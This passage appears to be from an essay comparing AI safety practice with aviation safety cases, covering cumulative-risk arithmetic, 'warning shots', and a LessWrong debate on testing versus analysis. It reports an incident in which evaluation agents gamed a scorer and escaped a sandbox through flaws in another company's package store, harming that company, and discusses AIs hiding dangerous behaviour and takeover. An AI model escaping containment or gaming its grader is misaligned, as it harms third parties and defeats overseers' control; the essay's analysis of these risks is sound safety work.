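If each new generation of AI has a 1 per cent chance of such a failure, the chance of avoiding one over 50 generations is only about 60 per cent. If learning halves the risk with each generation, starting from 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding failure stays above 98 per cent however many generations follow. But if each increase in capability cancels out what developers have learned, the risk stays at 1 per cent per generation and the cumulative risk keeps growing. These figures are only illustrations, and people disagree widely about the real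 ones. LeCun, for example, thinks a sudden takeover by AI belongs in science fiction.

People who accept that an irrecoverable failure is possible can still favour iteration, on the grounds that smaller failures will come first and reveal the causes of the large one. OpenAI takes this view of the Hugging Face incident, which it calls a "warning shot". The argument holds only if the small failures are visible and have the same causes as the large one. An AI that behaved well until it could do serious harm would provide no warning shots. The July agents did very little to hide from people, so they are evidence that developers get some warnings, but not that every dangerous system will provide them.

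Even when failures are small, it matters who has to tolerate them. In a flight test, professionals accept the risk so that passengers don't have to. OpenAI's evaluation was supposed to be the equivalent of a ground test, but it harmed another company that had not agreed to take part. A developer can reasonably learn from failures in its own laboratory, but it needs strong assurance that they will stay there.

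### A tested aircraft or an argued one

A LessWrong post, *Safety cases explained*, asks what evidence would persuade you to board a new Boeing. The company might tell you it had made 100 test flights with no crashes and only minor problems. Or it might say it had analysed all the known ways the aircraft could fail and had evidence that each wouldn't happen or would be contained. The post suggests that most people would prefer the analysis, and says that current AI safety looks more like the test flights.

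A commenter, Seth, strongly preferred the test flights. He wrote that people who say they have thought of everything often turn out to have missed something that seemed irrelevant, such as the moonrise that once set off a nuclear early-warning system. He thought the danger would be even greater with an AI smarter than its developers. He said that with AI that might be able to take over, 100 successful tests would give him better than a 99 per cent chance of survival if the real "flight" was of the same type.

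His figure is about right under the simplest Bayesian rule, which gives a 101/102 chance that the next flight will also succeed. But an airline that crashed once in every 102 flights could not stay in business. Test flights alone can justify one desperate trip, but not regular service. The rest of the confidence has to come from the analysis, which has the weakness Seth identified.

The disagreement turned out to be small. Seth wanted both analysis and testing, with the analysis used to design harder tests, such as flying through bad weather and flocks of birds. The post's author agreed that a good analysis must include test results, and accepted that even capable reviewers would miss some possibilities. Aircraft manufacturers combine the two in a similar way. Seth's condition that the real flight resemble the tests is hard to meet for AI, because a new model may have abilities its predecessors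 lacked or may recognise the tests.

The analysis also needs requirements as definite as those for flight software, and AI developers mostly lack them. In July, the agents' reasoning focused on satisfying a scorer that, in OpenAI's version, did not check whether they had used the intended solution. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. It learned partly from failure that this requirement was missing, as Airbus learned of a missing requirement at Warsaw. The counter-argument from flight software gives developers no method for writing such requirements in advance.

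For this reason, a rule requiring developers to make an aviation-style argument before proceeding might stop the most advanced work altogether. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* predicts that companies will not hold back voluntarily just because they can't make such an argument. It adds that the more responsible companies probably shouldn't hold back, presumably because doing so would leave the field to less responsible ones.

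Prior assurance has more to offer for the ordinary software around a model. The requirement that no agent in a sandbox can reach the internet is as definite as any requirement for a fuel pump, and engineers can review and test the code that enforces it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through unknown flaws in another company's package store. DO-178C requires manufacturers to obtain evidence about how their suppliers worked, and AI developers could ask for the same before relying on a supplier's software to contain an agent. They would also have to test that software against agents trying to escape, which aviation's standards have never needed to cover.
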